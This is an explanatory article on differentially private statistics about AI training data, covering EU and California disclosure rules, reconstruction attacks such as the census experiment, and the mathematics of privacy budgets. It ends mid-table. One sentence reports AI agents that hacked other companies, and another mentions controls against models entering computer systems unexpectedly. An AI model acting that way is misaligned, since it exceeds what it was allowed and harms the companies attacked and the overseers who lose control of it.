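# Differentially private statistics about AI training data: what auditors could check and what the privacy guarantee covers

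## What do auditors want to know about training data, and what do developers publish now?

Differentially private statistics about AI training data are summary figures, such as the share of a text collection that is not in English, that a developer publishes after adding a measured amount of random noise. The noise limits what anyone can learn from the figures about a single person or document. Publishing these statistics is one proposed way to tell the public more about training data. Developers of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, disclose very little about their training data, although regulators, researchers, copyright holders and the people who appear in the data all have reasons to ask.

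### What a frontier model's corpus contains

A model's corpus is all the text and other material used to train it, at every stage. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

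Much of this data comes from the open web. OpenAI took text from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and gathered more pages with its own crawler, GPTBot, which visits websites and copies what it finds. Other companies gave it access to non-public material, such as archives. Some data came from individuals who use ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, since OpenAI may train on their interactions unless they opt out. Earlier OpenAI models generated synthetic data, partly to fill in languages and subjects where specialised data is scarce. OpenAI and its vendors also created custom data, in some cases with experienced professionals who wrote examples of office work.

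Developers use these materials at different stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large, general collection of data. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model with smaller, selected datasets, such as model answers to instructions or examples of safe behaviour. Post-training data makes up a small share of the total tokens but has a large effect on how the model behaves, so a figure for the pre-training text alone can mislead. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, and California law counts testing, validating and fine-tuning as training.

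People end up in a training corpus for ordinary reasons. In *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI*, Breunig (2023) described using California's privacy law to ask the company what data it held about him. He already knew some of the answer, since Common Crawl contains his personal web pages and email address, the code-sharing site GitHub has his account and code, and Wikipedia mentions him by name. He had published most of this himself, though not with AI training in mind. Private conversations with a chatbot are more sensitive. Developers acknowledge in general terms that their training data can include personal information. Anthropic writes that its data may have "incidentally captured" it, and OpenAI says that it filters its data to reduce personal information, which is a weaker claim than removing it.

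### Three kinds of claim an auditor may check

Some claims, such as "8% of tokens are not English", concern the data mix, meaning the shares of a corpus by language, source, topic, date or kind. To check this one, someone has to label each document by language, count the tokens under each label and divide by the total. A company planning to build a product on the model for Finnish or Maltese speakers would want the result. The European Commission justifies its disclosure rules in much the same way, saying that firms using a model should be able to judge how diverse its data is.

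Claims about bias concern how the corpus portrays groups of people. Checking the claim that "women and men appear equally often as doctors" means counting the passages in which a doctor is a woman and those in which a doctor is a man. Somebody must first decide which passages count, because a plural, a job advert or a character in a novel could each be included or excluded.

A provenance claim is a statement about where training data came from, or whether a particular work or source was used. "No pirated books" is a demanding example, because a single pirated book makes it false. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two parties with an interest in such claims: a scholarly publisher that suspects a developer of training on its journals, and an AI company that suspects a competitor of fine-tuning on its proprietary reasoning data. Researchers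 who test models also have an interest, because a high score may show only that the test questions were in the training data.

According to Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI published the exact mix of training data for GPT-3, the model behind ChatGPT's first success, but released no such information for GPT-4. Since then, developers have made most new disclosures because a law required them to.

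### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, whether free or paid, with exceptions for certain security, aviation and defence systems. Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, including:

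1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which general ranges are enough;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
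8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers;
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose;
10. the period of collection;
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

Seven of the twelve items on the list can be answered with a yes, a no or a date. No item requires developers to report how much of the data is in any language or how the data portrays any group. An article on the legal news site Conventus Law points out that the statute does not define "high-level", provides no compliance mechanism and has no provision on trade secrets. Enforcement may still be possible through the state's Unfair Competition Law, as Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) discusses.

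OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in five paragraphs totaling fewer than 300 words. It lists four sources: publicly available data, data from third-party partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It names no datasets or owners, and gives the number of data points as "trillions of tokens". OpenAI says the data may include copyrighted material and personal information, and that it started collecting data around 2018.

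That last date is odd because OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives approximately March 2013 as the start of GPTBot's data collection. The two dates may measure different things, such as the age of the web pages and the start of the company's own work, but neither document explains the difference and an outsider cannot settle it.

Other companies have taken the same broad approach. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings that follow the statute, but it describes its sources just as generally, as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many developers to model their statements on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), those two statements omit the dataset-level details that the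 companies consider competitively sensitive.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a form the Commission issued on July 24, 2025. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

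The form records the size of the corpus very coarsely. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of ten thousand and the top one has no upper limit, so two providers can tick the same box even if one trained its model on ten times as much text as the other. The European Commission explicitly says that providers need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* reports that the campaign group proposed precise figures for the size and mix of datasets, but that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, settled for broad ranges.

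Bias gets even less attention. A provider should describe demographic or regional features of the data, but only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give.

The form is more useful on provenance. A provider must name every large public dataset it used, where "large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or images. It must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For commercially licensed data, the provider only has to say whether it used any and give the type of media. The summary does not list individual works, but the Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders who ask about a particular domain.

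If a provider trains the model further on new data that makes the summary out of date, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these requirements with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a specific work.

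The prospect of fines seems to have led some developers to publish summaries of their training data. Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that, as of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any summaries on the Commission's form. Google's summary for its Gemini 3 Pro models is dated July 2, 2026. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 followed on July 29 and 30, days before enforcement began.

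The completed forms often contained little detail. The form calls for a list of domains, but OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra is one sentence naming types of website, among them "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". OpenAI answers the question about commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders by ticking "Other", which is not an option on the Commission's form. It describes the languages as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage", which an auditor cannot compare with a figure like 8%.

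OpenAI can point to some support on the domains, because the European Commission writes in its notice that the list may take "a summarised narrative form". But the form that developers fill in and the Commission's *General FAQ* both plainly describe a list.

AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects the EU summaries and grades them from A+ to F. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl also did not say which version they used. Common Crawl publishes dated versions, so a researcher who knew the version could look up which pages it holds.

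By early December the group had found 80 summaries and counted 46 models that appeared to lack one. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark each get a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets a C+ and a C. The French company Pleias is near the top, with an A+ on both measures for two of its models, as is the Swiss AI Initiative, with an A and an A+ for its model Apertus. The grades reflect one group's reading of the law, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the method. They still show that the Commission's form allows for much more information than frontier developers provide.

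Researchers at Stanford University run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how much AI companies disclose. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) also cites the index's December 2025 finding that the make-up of training data remains among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, particularly how companies acquire the data and what its characteristics are. Orr doubts that longer lists of contents would be enough, because a list does not show why a developer included something or how its crawler chose which pages to collect. Such choices can tilt a corpus towards older, well-linked, English-language sites. The objection is fair, and it applies to every kind of disclosure, including statistics.

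### Who the auditors are

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the strongest legal powers. It can demand documentation under Article 91 of the AI Act, run its own evaluations of models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary.

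Training data may not be the EU's top priority. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the EU may investigate OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026 over AI agents that hacked other companies.

Under a September 2026 accord with the White House, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's description of their job, which is "to monitor model safety". The related internal controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The published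 commitments do not mention training data, so an auditor who wanted to examine the corpus would probably have to argue that model safety depends on it.

Advocates of stronger audits have had similar priorities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts to verify developers' safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information, including training processes. The audits would cover four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Training data could bear on several of these, but the data mix and copyright are not separate categories.

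Some auditors have no mandate, such as academics, journalists, publishers and individuals who wonder whether a model learned from their writing. They can ask developers, but often don't get an answer. Researchers at UCLA and USC sent personal-data requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and none of the responses addressed the question about AI training data, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. Regulators can demand documents in confidence, but everyone else depends on what developers publish and so has the most to gain from better published figures.

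### Why developers say so little, and what they could publish instead

Developers treat the contents of a corpus, and how they select and combine the data, as trade secrets. xAI, the maker of Grok, has challenged AB 2013 in court, partly on this ground. The European Commission largely accepts the argument, and designed its form so that providers don't have to reveal exactly how they curate their data.

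Lawsuits also discourage developers from disclosing their sources. A developer that names a source may give evidence to a copyright holder, and Orr writes that copyright litigation has given companies an incentive to be opaque. AIAL found that none of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it had read. Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, reports that an OpenAI representative publicly told California lawmakers not to require developers to disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

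Privacy is the most respectable reason for developers to withhold information about their training data, and it is a good reason to withhold the raw corpus. Nobody could responsibly publish trillions of tokens that include email addresses and chatbot conversations. Privacy less clearly justifies withholding a total or a percentage, because that depends on what a determined reader can extract from such figures.

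Differential privacy is meant to deal with that problem. A randomised procedure is differentially private if any given output is almost as likely whether or not any one unit's data, such as one document or one person's data, is included. Under the proposal, the developer would act as the curator, the party that holds the raw data and computes the release. It would count what auditors want counted, such as tokens in each language or mentions of women and men as doctors, add noise, and publish the results with a number measuring how strong the protection is. This would not require a new law, because the EU form has a space for optional comments in most of its sections and the European Commission allows providers to disclose more than the minimum. However, the method is aimed at the privacy objection, and a company worried mainly about competitors or a copyright suit may be no more willing to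 publish a noisy percentage than an exact one.

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published differentially private statistics about its training corpus. AIAL mentions none in its overview of the 80 EU summaries it has found, and OpenAI's disclosures for California and for GPT-6 Astra contain only broad ranges and general descriptions.

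## Why can exact totals expose people, and what does differential privacy promise instead?

An exact total can expose someone, even though it names nobody, if a reader can compare it with another total that leaves out only that person's data. Suppose a developer reports in March that its corpus contains 412 documents about a rare disease in a certain town. In April, after deleting one woman's data at her request, the developer reports 411. Anyone who knows about the request, perhaps because she mentioned it online, can compare the totals and conclude that she had written about the disease. Privacy researchers call this a differencing attack.

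Better security would not have helped her, because nobody broke into anything. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* places differential privacy in this setting, where privacy is hard to ensure even when the data holder fully controls who sees the raw data.

A real corpus may change in thousands of ways between March and April, which would hide one deletion. But an attacker can also subtract one total from another within a single release. If a developer publishes the number of documents about the disease and the number of those outside one personal blog, the difference is the number on that blog.

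Rounding does not always protect people. To the nearest ten, 412 and 411 both become 410, which hides the woman's presence. But if the counts had been 415 and 414, they would have become 420 and 410, and the difference would have exposed her. Withholding small counts, another common precaution, would not have affected a number as large as 412.

### Rebuilding a dataset from its totals

An attacker with enough totals can rebuild most of a dataset, not just one person's data. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003 with a theorem that Ted calls "simple but devastating" in *Research highlights*, a blog post on privacy attacks.

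In their model, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as 1 for "has the disease" and 0 for "does not". An attacker can name any group of people and ask how many of them have a 1. The curator answers with an error of at most B, a fixed number.

The simplest version of the attack goes like this:

1. Ask about every possible group.
2. Write down every possible database, meaning every way of assigning 0s and 1s to the n people.
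3. Cross out any database that disagrees with any answer by more than B.
4. Pick any database that is left. At least one always is, because the true database never disagrees by more than B.

Whichever database the attacker picks must be close to the real one. Some people may have a 1 in the real database but a 0 in the attacker's. The true count for this group is its full size, and the attacker's count is zero. The curator's answer is within B of both, so the group has at most 2B members. The same reasoning limits the opposite mistake to 2B people, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4B people. With 1,000 people and answers off by at most 10, the attacker is right about at least 960 people.

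Nobody can ask about every group of 1,000 people, since there are more such groups than atoms in the universe, so Dinur and Nissim also gave a practical version of the attack. The attacker asks about somewhat more than n random groups and uses linear programming, a standard way of solving large systems of constraints, to find values that fit the answers. This recovers nearly everyone's bit if the errors are well below the square root of n, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people.

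*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes an attack on Diffix, a commercial system that adds noise to its answers to protect privacy. The attack used 3,500 queries for each of four groups of clients, one of which had 73 members, and recovered the data for all four groups perfectly.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that the theorem does not imply that every database can be uniquely reconstructed, because many different databases may fit the same published figures. The attacker also needs roughly as many answers as there are records, so a developer that publishes a hundred percentages about a corpus of billions of documents is in no danger of having the whole corpus rebuilt. The more realistic danger is to people in small categories, where a few figures can be enough to expose them.

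### The 2010 census

In 2018 the US Census Bureau tried to reconstruct its 2010 census data from the more than 150 billion statistics it had published. Many of these statistics described single census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau uses, and some blocks have only one resident. To protect privacy, the Bureau had relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households nearby before counting.

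*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that a block had only one resident, who was white. Another gives the sex and age of white residents, so this person was a man aged 25 to 29. A third shows that he was not Hispanic. Anyone can quickly combine the tables to get this full description, even though no single table contains it.

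For larger blocks, the researchers treated each published figure as an equation about unknown individual records and used an optimisation program to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations. They used only 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of 308.7 million people.

An early version of the experiment matched 46.48% of records exactly, or 70.98% if the age could be off by a year. The reconstructed records had no names, so *Equitable differential privacy* is mistaken in describing these people as re-identified. To attach names, the Bureau linked the records to commercial databases, which allowed it to identify more than 52 million people, according to the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

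The exact match rate is low mostly because the tables for blocks usually put adults in age ranges such as 25 to 29, so exact ages were partly guesswork. When Abowd and colleagues accepted the right age range instead of the exact age, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched the confidential ones.

#### Would guessing do as well?

Critics replied that these match rates mean little unless we know how often guesses would match by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, filled simulated blocks with random people and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Neighbours also tend to be alike, so guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block is right 77.8% of the time. Together, these guesses should match about 40.9% of records on every characteristic, not far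 below the Bureau's 46.48%. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* calls the exercise a "non-attack" and adds that census data is supposed to let people predict the majority race of a block.

Abowd and colleagues, who did the work as Bureau employees or contractors but express their own views, made the same comparison. The critics are right on the national average. Using the commercial databases, the attack linked 166 million people to a reconstructed record, which had the correct race and ethnicity for 68 million of them. Guessing the most common answer on each block was correct for 76 million.

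They reply that an average over everyone hides the people at risk. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as white alone in the 2020 census. Anyone can guess that a particular resident is white, and the guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the form, so it does not leak her answer. But if her race differs from that of most of her neighbours, a correct inference about it depends on her own census response.

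So the researchers looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age range, and who lived on a block where only one reconstruction fitted the tables. The commercial databases correctly placed 908,000 such people. The attack linked 587,000 of them to a record and got race and ethnicity right for 560,000, or 95.4%. Guessing the most common answer was right 3.3% of the time, a low rate because the group was chosen to differ from it. Guessing at random in proportion to the mix on the block is a fairer comparison, and was right 20.9% of the time.

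This seems to be a good answer to the objection about guessing, though for a smaller group than the headline figures imply. Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation also supports this answer for the smallest blocks. On blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses of age and sex were right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched just over 20% of records on all the characteristics. Ruggles and Van Riper suggest that most of the Bureau's errors on these blocks come from having to guess an exact age within a five-year range.

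Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, each attaching different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how much two valid reconstructions of a block could differ. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they could not differ at all once ages were grouped into ranges. Across the country, at most 20.1% of records could differ. An outsider can do this calculation with public data and so learn which reconstructed records are certain to match the file behind the tables. But that file already contained the swaps, so a record that matches it may still differ from a person's real answers.

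Using more tables also exposed more people in the experiment. An earlier analysis with 32 sets of tables had pinned down 83 million people in this way, and adding two more sets raised the number by 14.3 million.

Some of the disagreement is about whether the risk matters in practice. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, notes that there is no documented case of an outsider using the census to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that much of the information is easy to find elsewhere. Both points are reasonable, although a successful attacker would have little reason to announce the attack. Abowd and colleagues say they used race only as an illustration, and that the same method could reveal whether a child was adopted or a couple was in a same-sex marriage. A training corpus, which may include chatbot conversations, could contain far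 more sensitive facts.

#### What the Bureau did next

The Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data and repeated the attack, accuracy for the most exposed group fell from 95.4% to 21.7%, about what random guessing in proportion to the block's mix would achieve. Swapping half of all households instead reduced accuracy only to 76.4%. Withholding figures under rules like those of the 1980 census would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts.

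The Bureau has since had to stop using the method in new publications. The U.S. Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, which took effect on June 4, 2026, bans "noise infusion", a term that covers differential privacy and swapping. The Bureau must instead rely on coarser figures, such as ranges and rounded numbers, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and says the published 2020 results will not change. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, object that the order moves the Bureau back towards the standards of 1980, which the Bureau itself had called insufficient.

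The order does not apply to AI developers, and it contains no rebuttal of the reconstruction results. It does show that adding noise can provoke political opposition, even when the noise works as intended. People who rely on a statistic may not accept one that has been deliberately altered.

### The definition

Swapping failed partly because its designers had to guess what an attacker would know and do. Differential privacy avoids such guesses by putting a condition on the procedure that produces the figures. Dwork and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2006, building on the work of Dinur and Nissim. A procedure M is differentially private if

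Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit, and for every set of outputs S. The symbols have the following meanings:

- M is the randomised procedure. Here it might be "count the documents about the disease, add random noise and publish the result".
- D is a dataset, such as a corpus. D′ is the same dataset with one unit's data added or removed. The developer has to decide what a unit is, for example a document or a person.
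- S is any set of possible outputs, such as "all numbers above 412". The symbol ∈ means "is in".
- Pr means probability. All of the chance comes from the noise in M, and the data itself is fixed.
- The number e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets the limit e^ε on how many times more likely an output can become because of one unit. The limit is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10.
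- Delta (δ) is a small allowance for breaking that limit. When δ is zero, the limit has no exceptions.

Because the definition still holds when D and D′ are swapped, one unit's data also cannot make any output much less likely. If ε and δ were both zero, every output would be equally likely with or without any particular unit. Removing units one at a time then shows that the output would not depend on the data at all, so it would be perfectly private but useless.

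δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of units. A procedure that publishes each of a million records in full with a probability of one in a million satisfies the definition with δ equal to one in a million, yet on average it exposes one person completely.

An exact count fails the test whatever the value of ε. Let D be the corpus with the woman's document and D′ the corpus without it, and let S contain only the number 412. The exact count is 412 with probability 1 for D and probability 0 for D′, so the condition becomes 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ. This holds only if δ is 1, in which case any release would meet the condition. Rounded counts fail in the same way when one document moves the total across a rounding boundary.

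### Adding noise to a count

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) describes a server that calculates the true answer to a question and returns it with random noise added. The right amount of noise depends on sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one unit can change the statistic. If the unit is a document, a count of documents has a sensitivity of 1.

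The standard choice is Laplace noise. It is most likely to be close to zero, and larger values become exponentially less likely in both directions. A number called the scale, written b, sets how widely the noise spreads. If the true count is c, the probability density of publishing the number y is

(1/2b) × exp(−|y − c|/b)

where exp(x) is another way of writing e^x, and |y − c| is the distance between the published number and the true one.

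To see how much privacy this gives, compare the corpus with the woman's document, where c is 412, and the corpus without it, where c is 411. Dividing one density by the other gives

exp((|y − 411| − |y − 412|)/b)

The numbers 411 and 412 are 1 apart, so their distances from y differ by at most 1, and the ratio is at most exp(1/b). Setting b to 1/ε makes that limit e^ε for every y. The limit also holds for any set of outputs S, because the probability of a set is the sum, or integral, of the densities in it. This proves the condition with δ equal to zero.

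The same argument works for a statistic with any sensitivity. The distances can then differ by at most the sensitivity, so Laplace noise with a scale of sensitivity/ε is enough. Any smaller scale would break the condition. In the earlier example, the distances differ by exactly 1 when y is 412 or more, so the ratio is already at its limit.

At ε = 1, the noise on the disease count has a scale of 1. The probability of publishing a number above 412 is 50% if the woman's document is in the corpus and about 18% if it is not, a ratio of 2.7. The published figure will be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. An attacker who subtracts the April figure from the March one now gets 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, and can conclude very little from it.

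A count of 412 million documents needs the same amount of noise as a count of 412, so the error is trivial for large categories but can be serious for tiny ones. Token counts need more noise because a single document may contribute thousands of tokens. If each document can contribute at most 10,000 tokens, the noise scale at ε = 1 has to be 10,000.

### What epsilon means for an attacker's beliefs

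The definition concerns the probability of outputs, but people usually want to know what an attacker could come to believe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, connects the two. An attacker's odds after seeing the release equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. Differential privacy limits that ratio to e^ε. If the attacker starts with a probability p that the woman's document is in the data, and δ is zero, the probability afterwards can be at most

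p × e^ε / (1 − p + p × e^ε)

For a starting belief of 50% and ε = 1, the limit is 2.718 divided by 3.718, or 73%. The table gives the limits for other starting beliefs and values of ε.

| Epsilon | Starting belief 50% | Starting belief 1% | Starting belief one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7 in a million |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 20 in a million |
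| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 2.2% |

These are the worst cases, and an attacker often learns less. If the developer publishes 411.5, which is equally likely with or without the woman's document, an attacker who started at 50% stays there. If the developer publishes 412 or more, the attacker moves to 73%. The attacker's belief can also fall, but at ε = 1 it cannot drop from 50% to below 27%. When δ is greater than zero, the attacker has a small chance of learning more than the table shows.

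At ε = 10, the guarantee allows someone who already had a reasonable suspicion to become nearly certain. Such a release may not expose anyone, but the guarantee no longer rules out exposure, so any reassurance has to come from other evidence, such as tests of actual attacks. Organisations do publish data with values this high, so readers can learn little from the label "differentially private" without knowing the epsilon.

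The limits hold whatever the attacker already knows. In the worst case, the attacker has every other document in the corpus and wants to find out about just one. The comparison of 412 with 411 assumed this, because the attacker knew that the count had to be one or the other. Other background knowledge, such as a rumour that the woman is ill, is included in the attacker's starting belief, and the same formula applies. The limits also hold if more information becomes available after publication, such as a marketing database leaked in ten years' time. A similar database could undo the swapping of 2010.

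Differential privacy limits how much one unit's data can affect a release, so it does not stop people from learning general facts. A differentially private release could still show that nearly everyone in Lincoln County is white, and a reader could infer that any given resident is probably white.

### The guarantee belongs to the procedure

Nobody can tell from a table alone whether it is differentially private. Suppose one developer counts 412 documents, adds noise at ε = 1, rounds the result and publishes 412, which happens about 39% of the time. Another developer publishes the exact count, which is also 412. The two tables are identical, but only the first is differentially private. Whether a figure is differentially private depends on which other numbers the developer could have published and how likely each was.

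The developer therefore has to follow the procedure even when the result looks wrong. If the noise turns 412 into 419 and the developer redraws it until the figure is closer, the procedure is no longer the one in the proof, and the stated epsilon no longer applies.

For the same reason, anyone assessing a privacy claim has to examine how the developer produced the figures. The US standards agency NIST has published guidance on doing so, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025).

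### Processing, groups and repeated releases

Three theorems cover what happens to the guarantee when people edit the figures, when several units belong together, and when a developer publishes more than one statistic.

Post-processing means doing anything to a released figure without going back to the raw data, and it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. If the noisy count of documents in a rare language is −0.8, the developer can publish 0 instead. It can also round figures, turn them into percentages or adjust them so that they add up. These edits preserve the guarantee because any edited result corresponds to a set of noisy figures that would have led to it, and the definition of differential privacy already limits the probability of every such set. The same reasoning covers attackers, because they can only process the released figures, whatever their computing power or software.

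Group privacy is the weaker protection that differential privacy gives to several related units together. Suppose the unit is a document and the woman wrote five about her illness. Removing one document can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all five can change it by up to e^(5ε). With ε = 1 for each document, her guarantee is only ε = 5, and someone who starts with even odds that her documents are in the corpus could become 99.3% sure. Removing them would also lower the count from 412 to 407, a larger change than the noise, which is usually 3 or less. When δ is above zero, it also grows with the size of the group.

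Under the composition rule, the privacy losses of several releases from the same data add up. If a developer publishes two tables, each at ε = 0.5, together they have an epsilon of 1. With independent noise, the probability of a particular pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities, so the factors e^0.5 and e^0.5 multiply to give e^1. Twenty such tables have a total epsilon of 10, which can raise a 50% prior to as much as 99.995%. The deltas also add up. The rule still applies if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

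Repeated answers weaken privacy. Suppose the developer published the disease count a hundred times, with fresh noise at ε = 1 each time. An attacker could average the figures to cancel most of the noise. The average would have a standard deviation of only 0.14, enough to tell 412 from 411 almost every time. Under the composition rule, the series has a total epsilon of 100, which gives practically no protection. Differential privacy uses this rule to deal with the problem that Dinur and Nissim found. Each answer uses part of a fixed privacy budget, so a developer that wants to publish more figures must either make each one noisier or raise the budget, which weakens the guarantee.

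Adding up the ε values sometimes overstates the privacy loss. If each document has exactly one language label, adding a document changes only one of the language counts, so the developer can publish the counts for every language at ε = 1 and the total is still 1. For figures that do overlap, proven rules can give a lower total if the developer accepts a small δ. A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 add up to 10 under the basic rule, but to about 6.3 under one of these tighter rules with a δ of one in a million.

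## How would a developer compute and publish the protected summaries?

A developer would decide whom the guarantee protects, label every document, limit how much any one person can contribute to the totals, and choose which tables to publish. It would then split a privacy budget between the tables, add noise, and publish the results along with the settings. The developer has to make almost all of these choices before anyone looks at the totals, because a setting chosen to suit the data can reveal something about it.

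### A worked release

Suppose a developer wants to publish five tables about its corpus, covering languages, types of source, dates, topics and the web domains that supplied the text. The total privacy budget is ε = 2 and δ = 10^-10. A real release would use the same arithmetic.

The developer first chooses the privacy unit, because every later number depends on it. *DP-fy your DATA*, a tutorial by Vassilvitskii, Ponomareva and colleagues at Google, lists "What is a user?" as the first design decision. In this example the unit is a person, so the guarantee covers everything one person wrote, whether that is a single comment or a thousand blog posts. This assumes the developer knows who wrote what, which is very hard to establish for web text.

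Next, a classifier labels each document with a language, a type of source (such as news or forums), a year and one topic from a fixed list. Labelling uses none of the privacy budget as long as each label depends only on the document itself. A classifier trained on separate data meets this condition. If the developer instead used its newest model, which learned from the same corpus, one person's text could affect the labels on other people's documents.

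The developer also needs to cap how much each person contributes, or one prolific writer could change a total by any amount. Suppose it counts at most 10,000 tokens per person in each table. If a forum user wrote 240,000 tokens in English and 60,000 in Finnish, the developer would scale her counts down to 8,000 and 2,000. Adding or removing her would then change the language table's rows by at most 10,000 tokens in total, however many languages she uses, so Laplace noise with a scale of 10,000/ε on each row is enough. The cap also changes what the table measures, because heavy writers count for less than their share of the corpus.

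The domain table counts people instead of tokens, and each person counts towards only one domain. The full budget looks like this:

| Table | Epsilon | Most that one person can change it | Scale of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 0.4 | 10,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens |
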